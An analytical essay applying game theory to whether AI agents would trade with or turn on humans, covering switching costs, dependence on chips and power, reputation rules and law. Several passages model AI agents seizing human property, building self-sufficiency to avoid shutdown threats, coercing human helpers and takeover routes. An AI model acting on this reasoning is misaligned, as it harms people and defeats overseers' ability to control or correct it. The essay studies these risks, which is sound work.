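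Some people reply that force usually takes more resources than trade. If humans could talk to mosquitoes, supplying them with stored cattle blood in return for not biting would take fewer resources than hunting down every mosquito. On this view, trade fails mostly because the parties can't coordinate, not because one is far stronger. Better technology would change the comparison only if it reduced the resources needed for force faster than those needed for trade.

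An attack is a one-time expense, but its benefits can last. Suppose an agent pays people 5 a year for land and materials it could seize, and gains 1 a year from their willing help, which would stop if it attacked. Seizing the land would bring it a net 4 a year. If it values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's, the total is worth 40, so it would attack if the attack cost less than 40. At 99%, the figure is 400. Greater patience therefore makes conquest more attractive here, although it sustains cooperation in a repeated game.

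An AI agent would lose more than it gained by attacking people if their help were worth more to it than what they own. Labour and cooperation cannot simply be seized, as Grace argued about ants, so an agent that needed skilled repairs would lose them by attacking the people who made them. If help were worth 6 a year and property 5, an attack would not pay even if it cost nothing. The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent wants people's help or their property. As robots learn to do more physical tasks, the agent has less help to lose, while people still occupy land and use energy.

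European settlers in North America both traded with Native Americans and took their land. They traded for furs and deerskins, which they could not easily get without Native hunters' skill. Wampum, shell beads made by Native Americans, was at times legal currency in Massachusetts. The settlers also bought large areas of land, but they took a great deal more through war and treaties signed under pressure, despite many years of profitable trade.

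Debove and colleagues say that fair shares could not evolve in their model if the strong could force the weak to deal with them or stop the weak from dealing with each other. They think this is hard, because the strong would have to spend most of their time watching the weak instead of producing anything. That may be true when people guard people, but AI agents could watch with much less effort, and an agent that ran the payment system or messaging service people relied on could block their dealings without following anyone around.

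### Giving AIs the right to contract, own and sue

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights, which would change the choice between trade and force. AIs could then make enforceable contracts, hold property and sue people who wronged them. At present they have no such protection, so an owner can switch an AI off, alter it or break a promise to it. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has reason to strike first, and humans who suspect this have reason to shut it down.

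The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma. In an illustrative case, each side gets 5 if both keep the peace and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 7 and the other gets 0. Attacking earns each side 2 more whatever the other does, so both attack.

Now suppose the two can make contracts that courts will enforce, and that trade is worth an extra 3 to each as long as the peace lasts. Keeping the peace with a peaceful partner then earns 8 and attacking earns 7, so neither side has a reason to break the peace first. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, earning 2 instead of 0, so contract rights work only if each side believes the other will respect them. AIs would need to see courts rule in their favour, and humans would need some evidence of what the AIs intended.

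With these numbers, the AI does better by keeping the peace only if it gains more than 2 from trade. If better machines cut its gain to 1, keeping the peace would earn it 6, and attacking would still earn 7. Humans might still gain a lot from buying what AIs made, so they would want the peace to continue after the AIs had stopped benefiting from it. Legal rights let people sell what they have but don't give them more to sell.

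But people could also pay with property. With the AI's gain from trade at 1, people who handed over a further 1.5 would raise its payoff from peace to 7.5 and keep at least 3.5 themselves. This is possible because fighting destroys value, so the attacker gets only 7, while peace produces at least 10 in all. If an AI could seize everything intact and get 10 by attacking, people would have to give up nearly everything to keep the peace. The proposal could therefore still protect people with little labour to sell, provided they owned something and an attack would destroy a lot of value. Each payment would also leave the AI richer for the next negotiation, so the same payment might not be enough the following year.

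AIs might have a separate reason to respect human property. If they relied on the same courts as humans for protection from one another, an agent that seized a person's land would weaken the rules that kept its own assets safe. This would protect humans only as long as AIs could not maintain courts that excluded them.

Giving AIs the right to own property and sign contracts would weaken humans' bargaining position, even if it worked as intended. Suppose an AI and its owner produce 10 units of value together. Without those rights, the AI has no outside option except escape, so the owner keeps all 10. Once the AI can earn 7 elsewhere, the owner can keep at most 3. People would be giving up most of their bargaining power over AIs they could still control in return for a better chance of peace with AIs they couldn't.

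## Switching costs and dependence on human-built infrastructure

An AI agent may keep working with people even when it has a better alternative, because of switching costs, the one-time losses from replacing a partner. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), the economist Paul Klemperer traces these costs to investments that a buyer has made in its current seller and would have to make again with a new one. For example, someone who changes software has to learn the new program. AI systems depend on chips, power lines and mines that people built and still operate, so an AI agent's switching costs could be very large.

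### When it is worth leaving

Suppose an agent pays a human firm to maintain its servers. After the bill, the firm's work is worth 8 a year to the agent, and the work of a rival firm that uses robots would be worth 10. The agent would therefore gain 2 a year in partner value by moving to the rival. Moving would also have a one-time switching cost of 25, which covers new contracts, new training and some days offline.

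The agent also spent 30 some years ago on teaching the human firm about its servers. That money is gone whether the agent stays or leaves, so it gives the agent no reason to stay. The cost of teaching the rival, which is part of the 25, does give it a reason.

Let a be the yearly advantage of the alternative and K the switching cost. Here δ is the weight the agent gives to a gain next year compared with the same gain now. The agent stays while

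a/(1 − δ) < K.

If switching gives the agent an advantage of a = 2 per period and the discount factor is δ = 0.9, the total advantage is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, so the agent won't switch if the switching cost is above 20. Hendrycks's argument left out this calculation, though the version here doesn't include third parties.

| Weight on next year's gains (δ) | Worth of 2 a year | Does a cost of 25 keep the agent? |
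|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 20 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 40 | No |
| 0.99 | 200 | No |

Patience sustains cooperation in a repeated game, but here it makes an agent more likely to leave its human partners, because the gains from leaving come later. An agent that expects to run for decades would give up 25 now to gain 2 a year, but one that expects its developer to replace it next year wouldn't.

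The tie also weakens if the cost of leaving falls, though more slowly than the rule suggests. Suppose K starts at 40 and drops by a fifth every year as robots get cheaper. By year 4 it is 16.4, and leaving has become worthwhile. But if the agent waits another year, K will be 13.1, which is equivalent to 11.8 in year 4. Waiting therefore saves 4.6 and gives up only 2. The agent does best to leave in year 8, when K is 6.7 and waiting another year would save less than 2, though people might mistake those four extra years for loyalty.

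### Easy exit and cheating

Switching costs also affect how partners treat each other. In the game with b = 3 and c = 1, a defector who changes partners after every round earns 3 a round, while partners who stay together and keep cooperating earn 2 each. Berker and Conitzer (2024) call such players serial defectors in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*. They add that AI agents such as trading bots might hide their identity more easily than people can.

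If players can leave freely and know nothing of each other's past, a population in which everyone cooperates from the first round is unstable, because serial defectors can invade it. One remedy from game theory is to make every partnership start with a low payoff. If both partners defect in the first round and cooperate from the second, a serial defector earns 0 and then 3 with each new partner. This averages 1.5 per round, less than the 2 it could earn by staying.

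Berker and Conitzer call the low-payoff opening a hazing period. They prove that for very patient players, the payoff lost by starting again must exceed the gain from cheating. In their example, each player gets 4 if both defect, 5 from half-hearted cooperation and 8 from full cooperation. Cheating a full cooperator brings 14, a gain of 6. With one opening round at 4 instead of 8, a player who starts again loses only 4, so players would keep cheating and leaving. Adding a second round at 5 raises the loss to 7, and cooperation holds. More such rounds would also deter cheating but would lower payoffs unnecessarily. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) found that populations in which players copy the more successful strategies tended to settle on longer hazing periods than they needed.

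A loss from changing partners can also deter cheating, without the bad opening rounds. If an agent loses 25 every time it changes partners, it won't risk being dropped in order to cheat someone out of 10. But this works only if the other side can leave without losing too much. People who are locked in to an agent can't credibly threaten to leave, so the agent can treat them worse. Klemperer describes how firms attract customers with bargains and then overcharge them once they are locked in, as when a cheap printer needs expensive ink.

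Easy exit can also help cooperation. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations of 100 players with and without the option to leave. Average cooperation was 42% higher with the option over the range of payoffs and continuation probabilities tested, though the exact figure depends on that range. Players who left defectors and stayed with cooperators ended up mostly with each other, while the defectors went back to a pool full of defectors. Learning programs can discover this policy by themselves. *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024) reports that its programs found "Out-for-Tat", in which a player responds to a defection by leaving.

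In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues note that defectors in a large population can escape punishment by moving from partner to partner, while those in a small one risk isolation. An AI agent that can deal with millions of strangers is in a very large population, which suggests that it could escape punishment too. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, let players end their association and live alone. This option made cooperation easier when its payoff was neither too high nor too low. AI systems cannot currently live alone, and whether that changes depends on what they still need from people.

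### What AI systems need from people

Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR defined a self-sufficient AI population in a post at the start of 2026. It consists of AI systems together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they use, and it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to keep the power on and repair their chips and buildings. To grow, they would eventually need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power stations. Yamakawa (2024) calls the abilities involved "self-sustaining technologies" and argues that they differ fundamentally from intelligence, so an AI could surpass people at every kind of reasoning and still be unable to keep itself running.

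For each need, some of what AI systems use is already built and some of it is work that people do day after day:

| Need | Already built | Work people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip making | Chips in use, factories, etching machines, manuals | Adjusting and repairing the machines, often by unwritten know-how |
| Electricity | Power stations, lines, solar panels | Repairs, fuel supply, storm damage |
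| Data-centre upkeep | Buildings, cooling systems, spare parts | Replacing failed parts, fixing leaks |
| Mining and transport | Mines, roads, ports, stocks of metal | Jobs at each site that machines can't finish |
| Robots | Existing robots and the factories that make them | Repairing robots and loading them with parts |
| Networks | Cables, exchanges, satellites | Climbing poles and entering crawl spaces to replace cable |
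| Bank accounts and legal identity | Records of balances and companies | Honouring the balances, enforcing contracts |

Only the work in the last column ties an agent to people. A power line carries current whether or not the people who built it are still around. Existing assets make leaving easier. Suppose it would cost 40 to replace everything an agent uses, including 30 for things people have already built. If the agent can buy or take those things, leaving costs only 10, and an advantage of 2 a year would be enough for it to leave. The assets wear out, but they give the agent time to replace them. With enough spare chips for five years, it has five years to learn to make new ones.

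Infrastructure may be of little use without the people who run it. In an interview published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Cotra consider what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating such work is profitable, and that very capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. If she is right, workers make AI less dependent on them whenever they let a machine record what they do.

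An agent could seize a building and use it, but a bank balance is a promise by people and buys nothing if they break it. An agent therefore needs a bank account and a legal identity for as long as it buys from people, including when it hires them online to run errands. Agents that traded only with each other could keep their own ledger.

The needs also depend on one another. An agent that had automated everything except the repair of power lines would still lose power after a bad storm. Automating six of the seven kinds of work would greatly reduce the number of people it needed, but it would still need some until it had automated the seventh.

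### How much people and robots do now

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. She doesn't break the number down by industry. She would like someone to map which steps people do and which machines do, starting with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, and to track the number of people over time. The count would depend on whom the map included, because the people who repair the machines also need food, roads and doctors.

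Robots do a small part of the work that general-purpose machines would have to take over. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program each movement in advance. Cotra believes companies now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots and says they are not very useful yet. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for a full-sized one at $20,000.

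Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker. But this leaves out repairs, which Lee considers one of the main obstacles. The robot would save about $5,000 a week in wages, so it would never pay for itself if a motor in its elbow wore out every week and cost more than that to repair. Lee also points out that a simpler machine can usually do 90% of a job if a person carries the parts to it. If automation keeps spreading this way, people will still be necessary.

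### How soon AI systems could do without people

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, so smarter AI would make existing machines much more useful. She expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. She also thinks very capable AIs might skip robots and design microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks no existing robot hand comes close to a human one in touch and control. He expects it to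 take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. His caution comes from reporting on sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years ago and still aren't everywhere, for reasons he can't fully explain.

Binder argues that hardware is not what limits robots. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. This is good evidence that a crude machine can do skilled work when something intelligent controls it. It is weaker evidence about price, because operators used remote control where people could not be present and were willing to pay for it. An AI industry would need robots cheap enough to do everything else.

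Binder also estimates how fast the economy could grow if machines replaced all workers. He used 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy takes decades to double because nobody can manufacture workers to staff extra factories.

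These rates apply once the automated economy exists. Getting there would take longer, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce at first. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. He assumes no new technology, which makes the estimate conservative, but he also assumes AI that can do any remote job at a competitive price. He doesn't predict when such AI will arrive and says it could be 2030 or 2050.

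An economy could also grow explosively while it still depended on people. Binder considers the possibility that one task in 20 resists automation. Workers freed from the other 19 could then do that one, so output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. Today's output would require only about 175 million of the world's 3.5 billion workers, and that number would rise with output until everyone had work again. Binder expects AI systems to have automated the last tasks by then. If he is wrong, people would remain essential to an economy 20 times as large as today's, and in great demand.

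Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce without people, then manufacturing becomes atomically precise. They discuss a case for output eventually doubling every week. People are indispensable in the first phase but in a weak position, since the AI supplies the expertise and anyone with hands can follow its instructions. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society by directing workers through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes the workers wouldn't put up with it. In such a society, the AI would no longer need human experts, but it would still need tens of millions of people.

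### Threats that shorten the tie

People could try to use an agent's dependence to get better terms. Suppose leaving would cost the agent 30 and bring it no yearly advantage. At δ = 0.9, an extra charge of 3 a year adds up to 30, so people could apparently charge almost that much before it left. But suppose the agent can also spend 10 on robots and training that cut the cost of leaving from 30 to 5. Leaving would then cost 15 in all, and the agent will do it if people charge more than 1.5 a year. People can therefore charge only half as much as the original switching cost suggests.

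A sudden threat, such as one to cut off the power overnight, leaves no time to prepare, so an agent that expects one has to prepare in advance. If the threat would force it to hand over 30 units of resources, and using 10 units to prepare would reduce that loss to 5, preparing is worthwhile when the agent thinks the threat is more than 40% likely. It might therefore build its own power supply even if no one ever threatens it.

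Economists call the underlying difficulty the hold-up problem. In Che and Sákovics's *The Hold-up Problem*, it arises when a trading partner can take part of the return on an investment that is specific to the relationship. For example, an agent might spend 10 on training local electricians to look after its equipment and save 16 as a result. Once trained, the electricians could demand half the saving, leaving the agent with 8, less than it had spent. The agent therefore won't train them, although the training would have produced a net gain of 6 to share. A contract that fixed their pay beforehand would help. But Che and Sákovics explain that hold-up is especially hard to overcome when nobody can verify the investment, as with effort and skills, and when it is worth most within one relationship. Both are true of much of what an agent could invest in people, whereas a robot can't demand a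 share of the return afterwards.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (2004), the same two economists found that the holdup problem doesn't have to discourage investment if both sides are patient and can go on investing until they agree on terms. That gives some hope that humans and AI agents could keep building things they both need. But a patient agent also has more reason to invest in independence, because it would benefit for longer.

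People could reassure an agent by giving up some of their power over it, for instance by passing a law that guaranteed it electricity at a published price. They would not want to give up the power to switch off a dangerous agent, but they could limit that power to cases of proven misconduct. An agent that meant to behave would then have little reason to build its own electricity supply, although one that planned to misbehave would still have a strong reason to. Cotra suggests watching for steps towards self-sufficiency as a sign that an AI is trying to take over, but harmless agents might take the same steps if people often threatened them.

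Another approach is to make it harder for AI agents to leave. Klemperer describes how Gillette kept changing the design of its razors so that rivals could not sell blades for them. Governments could similarly ban robots from chip factories or power stations, but the ban would have to hold everywhere. Binder expects that if one US state banned the robots, the factories would move next door, and that some country would always be tempted to allow them because it would grow so much richer. A ban is more promising in chip making than in most industries because production is concentrated in few places, but that concentration also makes it easier for a determined rival to see what it has to copy.

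### Why a few specialists would not protect everyone

If AI systems needed only a few people, those people might be very hard to replace, but that wouldn't make anyone else safer. Suppose the last 10,000 engineers who can keep the chip factories running each need another 50 people to feed, house and teach them and care for their families. An agent would then have reason to look after about half a million people, fewer than one in 10,000 of those alive.

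The engineers could refuse to work unless the agent treated everybody well. But if 2,000 of them, a fifth of the total, were enough to keep the factories going, the strike would fail once that many gave in. Cotra similarly thinks that the danger of a takeover depends a great deal on whether AI systems need a million people or a thousand, because they might find a few hundred or a few thousand willing helpers, or coerce that many. She also thinks AIs could plausibly take control of the world while they still needed people for key physical tasks. An agent that depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive and able to work, but it doesn't need them to be free.

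Dependence on many ordinary workers in many places protects more of humanity than dependence on rare experts. Lee doubts that thousands of people could ever be enough, because a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile, and cables run under houses everywhere. An agent that relied on such workers would need millions of them across the world, and it would be much harder to coerce them all or to keep only the obedient ones. But each worker would be easy to replace and could ask for little more than the next person would accept.

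## Whether AI agents' reputations would depend on how they treat humans

People who are easy to replace can do little to an agent that cheats or abandons them. Other AI agents could do more by refusing to deal with an agent that had treated a human badly. This would also give agents a reason to keep the deals they made while humans still had leverage. Enough agents would have to hear of the bad treatment (q > c/b), as with any indirect reciprocity, and think less of the offender for it.

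### Assessment rules and the leading eight

Observers use an assessment rule to decide whether an act leaves someone in good or bad standing. Under the simplest rules, such as Nowak and Sigmund's scoring, only the act matters, so helping is good and refusing is bad. Second-order rules also depend on the recipient's standing, and third-order rules add the donor's earlier standing.

In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the rules of these kinds. Donor and recipient can each be in good or bad standing, and the donor can help or refuse, so a rule has to judge eight situations. It also has to say what a donor should do in four. That makes 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight under which almost everyone cooperates and no rare alternative can spread, and in 2006 they set out what the eight have in common. According to *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary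 reputations*, no other rules of this kind keep cooperation stable over a broad range of benefits and costs. Researchers call them the "leading eight":

| Donor's standing | Recipient's standing | What the donor should do | Standing after helping | Standing after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Good under four rules, bad under four | Good |
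| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies | Varies |

A donor can therefore refuse a cheat without losing standing, and a cheat can recover by helping someone in good standing.

How much a good name is worth decides whether donors follow the rule. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* gives a simple answer for second-order rules. Standing lasts until the player next acts as a donor, and on average the player needs help once before then. Good standing is therefore worth b. If observers misjudge each act with probability μ, helping someone in good standing is the better choice when

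(1 − 2μ)b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation survives as long as observers misjudge fewer than a third of acts. This assumes that all observers agree about everyone's standing. Humans who rely on gossip rarely agree that fully, but AI agents could come close by consulting a shared log.

None of the eight rules specifies who counts as a recipient. In the models, everyone is sometimes a donor and so has a standing. A human who can't help anyone can't earn one, so observers have to assume one. If they treat inability as refusal, the human is in bad standing and agents can ignore that person's requests without consequence. Under four of the eight rules, an agent in good standing would even damage its reputation by helping. Neglecting such people would hurt an agent's reputation only if observers gave them good standing without requiring any help in return.

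### Two rules that can both last

Suppose each AI agent receives one request for help per round. Four in five requests come from other agents, and one in five comes from a human who can't repay. Giving help lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and receiving it raises the payoff by 3. Since agents receive an average of 0.8 requests a round from each other, they also make an average of 0.8.

Under a wide rule, observers judge an agent by how it treats anyone who asks for help. Every agent then helps in every round, giving up 1 and receiving 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, for a net gain of 1.4. Under a narrow rule, observers ignore how agents treat humans, so agents help only each other. Each agent gives up 0.8 and still receives 2.4, for a net gain of 1.6.

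A lone agent can't get the 1.6 by refusing humans if the others follow the wide rule. Each time it refuses a human, it saves 1 but stays in bad standing until it next helps someone. Other agents turn down the 0.8 requests it makes on average in that time, so it loses 2.4. An agent that refused every human would be in bad standing a fifth of the time and earn 1.12 a round instead of 1.4.

The agent loses the 2.4 only if the agents it asks for help know about the refusal. If each knows with probability q, the expected loss is 2.4q, which exceeds the 1 it saves by refusing when q is above about 0.42. The ordinary threshold, c/b, would be a third. The threshold is higher here because an agent gives a fifth of its help to people who give none back, so it gains less from a good reputation.

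If more than about 58% of agents stopped caring how others treated humans, an agent would gain by refusing to help humans even if every refusal were public. Four of the leading eight reputation rules guard against this, because under them an agent also loses standing if it helps another agent known to have refused humans.

The narrow rule can last just as well once agents follow it. An agent that helped a human would lose 1 and gain no standing. An agent that tried to punish others for neglecting humans would do worse, because observers would see it refuse agents in good standing. Each refusal would save it 1 and lose it 3 in help. The loss is 3 instead of 2.4 because helping a human no longer restores its standing, so its bad standing lasts longer. Which rule agents followed might therefore depend on which one they started with. Most agents still work for humans, so they could start with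 the wide rule if they began keeping records of one another's conduct now.

Competition between groups favours the narrow rule. If a fraction h of requests comes from humans who can't repay, each agent earns (1 − h)b − c under the wide rule and (1 − h)(b − c) under the narrow one. The difference is hc, the cost of helping the humans:

| Share of requests from humans | Earned under the wide rule | Earned under the narrow rule |
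|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Suppose groups of agents grow in proportion to what their members earn. If one request in five comes from a human, the size of a group with the narrow rule relative to one with the wide rule almost quadruples in ten generations. If one request in a hundred comes from a human, that ratio rises by only about 5%. The wide rule is therefore safest if humans ask for little compared with what agents do for each other. This could happen if the agents' economy grew much larger than the human one, though humans would then also matter less to it.

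### Reputations that stop at the group's edge

Social psychologists have long observed that people cooperate more with members of their own group than with outsiders. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) showed how reputation alone could produce this. In its model, players know the personal reputations of people in their own group but judge everyone in another group by a single group reputation. Observers can apply different rules to dealings inside the group, dealings with outsiders, and other groups' dealings with each other.

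Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of behaviour and rules. He found some in which players helped everyone, some in which they helped outsiders half the time, and some in which they never helped outsiders. Nearly all of them are stable under the same condition,

r·b > c,

where r is the share of dealings that take place within the group. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of dealings must be internal. Which outcome occurs depends on how members judge one another's conduct towards outsiders. If a member can refuse a deserving outsider and stay in good standing, players never help outsiders. If observers apply one consistent standard to all dealings, only full cooperation is stable.

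No set of rules supports both full cooperation and favouritism. Masuda concludes that telling people to be kinder to outsiders won't work unless observers also change how they judge others. Similarly, an agent trained to help humans would be at a disadvantage if helping them didn't improve its reputation with other agents.

Masuda's result is more encouraging than the two-rule example because his outsiders can repay help. If four in five dealings are within the group, with b = 3 and c = 1, players earn 2 by helping everyone and 1.6 by helping only their own group. In the two-rule example, helping everyone earns only 1.4, because the humans give nothing back. In Masuda's model, a group also has a reason to police its members, because other groups stop helping a group with a bad reputation. Agents would have little reason to protect their collective reputation among humans if humans had nothing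 to withhold.

Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, found that favouritism can arise even if nobody prefers insiders. In their model, members of a group share information about reputations with each other but not with other groups. Favouritism was strongest under stern judging, one of the leading eight rules, which gives bad standing to anyone who helps a person in bad standing. Groups with separate records can disagree about who deserves help, and under a strict rule each disagreement can lead to another. If AI agents pooled their records in one place and people wrote their reviews in another, similar favouritism might arise even if no agent were hostile to humans.

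*Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) simulated how prejudice might spread among 100 agents in several subpopulations, who played 5,000 games between rounds of copying. An agent compared its own reputation with a possible recipient's before deciding whether to help. A prejudiced agent reduced the reputation of any outsider by a fixed fraction. Its own group accepted the reduced figure, so the agent could refuse to help outsiders without harming its reputation within the group.

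The simulations began without prejudice, and random mutations introduced it. How prejudiced agents became depended on whom they dealt with and whom they copied. The same level of cooperation, about 70%, could come with very different levels of prejudice. When agents had 80 to 90% of their dealings and did 90% of their copying within their own group, they marked outsiders down by an average of 60 to 70%. Agents that relied on outsiders needed a good reputation among them. When half of agents' copying and at most 10% of their dealings were within their own group, they marked outsiders down by at most about 10%.

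AI agents might move from the second situation towards the first. They now deal largely with people, but if they traded mostly with one another and learned from one another's successes, they would lose less by being prejudiced against humans. The simulation also suggests that this change would be hard to undo. A fully prejudiced population became more open only when nearly all its dealings were with outsiders, and the effect was stronger when there were many subpopulations. Unequal group sizes also made prejudice more likely. When one subpopulation had 10 agents and another had 90, prejudice took hold first in the small one, where copying spreads a successful strategy faster, and then in the large one.

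The size of these effects depends on the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit (c/b). Whitaker and colleagues set c/b at 0.7 and note that lower values produce less prejudice. In the two-rule example, c/b is a third. The outsiders in Whitaker and colleagues' model could also repay help, unlike the humans in the example. Even so, the model's agents were very simple, and Whitaker and colleagues conclude that prejudice could also emerge among autonomous machines.

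Experiments with people give milder results. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, divided 604 Japanese participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The participants then rated 16 donors on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated donors who refused a deserving recipient about 16 points lower than donors who refused an undeserving one, and this gap was about the same whether the dealings were within their own group or within the other. When the donor helped, however, the recipient's standing affected ratings by about 6 points more within their own group.

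People in this experiment therefore judged refusals outside their own group almost as they judged refusals within it. But the groups had no history, and participants' willingness to give didn't fully match their ratings. They said they would be more willing to give money to donors who had refused a deserving recipient than to those who had refused an undeserving one. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this.

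### Kindness to the weak as a signal

One reason the wide rule might hold is that observers learn something from how an agent treats those who can't return the help. Suppose agents are looking for long-term partners. An agent that means to cooperate can expect 2 a round, which comes to 20 at δ = 0.9. One that means to cheat gets 3 in the first round, and then its partner drops it. If agents accept only partners that have helped humans five times, giving up 1 each time, a cooperator gives up 5 to gain 20, but a cheat would give up 5 to gain 3. Only cooperators would find it worthwhile, so a record of helping humans would identify them. Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people who punish wrongs done to others gain in a similar way, because observers take the punishment as a sign of trustworthiness.

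The signal fails if a cheat can use the same record with several partners before the others find out. Cheating two partners would bring 6, more than the 5 it gave up. Agents can also tell humans from AIs, so an agent's kindness to humans might show only that it expected humans to be watching, and be weak evidence of how it would treat another AI.

Agents might also have better evidence about each other than how they treat humans. An agent could check how a possible partner had treated other AIs, or ask for a deposit of 5 that the partner would lose if it cheated. An honest partner would get the deposit back, but it wouldn't recover what it spent on helping humans. If agents could inspect each other's software and reliably predict behaviour from it, they would hardly need signals. But even developers can't yet do that with their own models, and an agent that knew which tests others used could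 prepare for them.

Agents that expected to become weak would have a stronger reason to care how other agents treat humans. An AI model may be obsolete within a year or two, and its successors could then treat it as it had treated others. It would benefit from avoiding partners that abandoned the weak. But it would learn more from how potential partners had treated obsolete AIs than from how they had treated people, unless few obsolete AIs were left to deal with.

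### Law that covers both humans and AIs

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people choosing a country to live in care less about whether its inhabitants share their values than about whether they can prosper there safely. When robots are far more capable than people, he argued, humans will be like retirees making that choice. They will have few skills to sell, but they can live on what they own if the inhabitants respect property. Hanson thinks humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans.

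AIs could still set up separate courts that excluded humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, gives two reasons why powerful agents might not do this. First, overturning the law takes a group that holds most of the power. Anyone who starts recruiting for such a plot risks punishment, as does anyone who hears of it and keeps quiet, and the larger the plot, the more likely someone is to report it. Second, once a majority has robbed one minority, its members have to worry that they might be in the next minority to be robbed.

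This second reason, fear of becoming the next victim, would protect humans best when they own little compared with the agents. Suppose 100 equally powerful AI agents own 10 units of property each, and humans own 50 in total. If the agents seize the humans' property and share it equally, each gains 0.5 units. An agent would oppose this if it thought the seizure would create more than a 5% chance of later losing its own 10 units. If humans owned 500 units, each agent would gain 5, and only a chance above 50% would deter it.

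Reputation may not protect humans, however, because they are unusually easy to single out. An agent can believe that robbing humans sets no precedent for robbing other AIs, since no equally clear line separates one group of AIs from another. AIs plotting against humans would also need to do less dangerous recruiting, because everyone could guess that the plot would divide AIs from humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore recommends blurring that line, with many kinds of robot, mixtures of human and machine, and friendships and trade between humans and AIs. It warns strongly against separate laws for the two groups. The contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs would fit this advice if the same courts handled everyone's cases, but not if AIs had their own legal code.

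Law also needs power to be spread out. An agent stronger than all the others combined would have no reason to obey, and three agents that together held half of all power could reach an agreement far more easily than thousands could. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly objected that law has to prevent anyone from centralising power. Firms or governments relying on law to protect humans would therefore have to keep any single developer's agents from becoming dominant.

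### Habits that carry over

AI agents that get used to cooperating with each other might cooperate with humans too, without considering whether they benefit. People similarly care for animals that can't return the care, probably out of some of the same feelings they have for their friends.

Selection would work against this habit only if agents gained more from telling humans and AIs apart than they lost by checking. In the two-rule example, an agent that singled out humans would save 0.2 a round where the narrow rule held, so checking who had made each request would be worthwhile if it reduced the agent's payoff by less than 0.2. If one request in a hundred came from a human, the check would have to reduce the payoff by less than 0.01. The habit can therefore survive if requests from humans are rare and hard to identify.

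But agents can often tell humans from AIs with almost no effort. People reply slowly, write differently and lack the digital credentials that a program can present in a fraction of a second. Agents may need to check those credentials anyway to avoid fraud, in which case they could tell the two apart without an extra check. The habit would then survive only if agents never used this information, or if observers penalised those that did.

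### What current models favour

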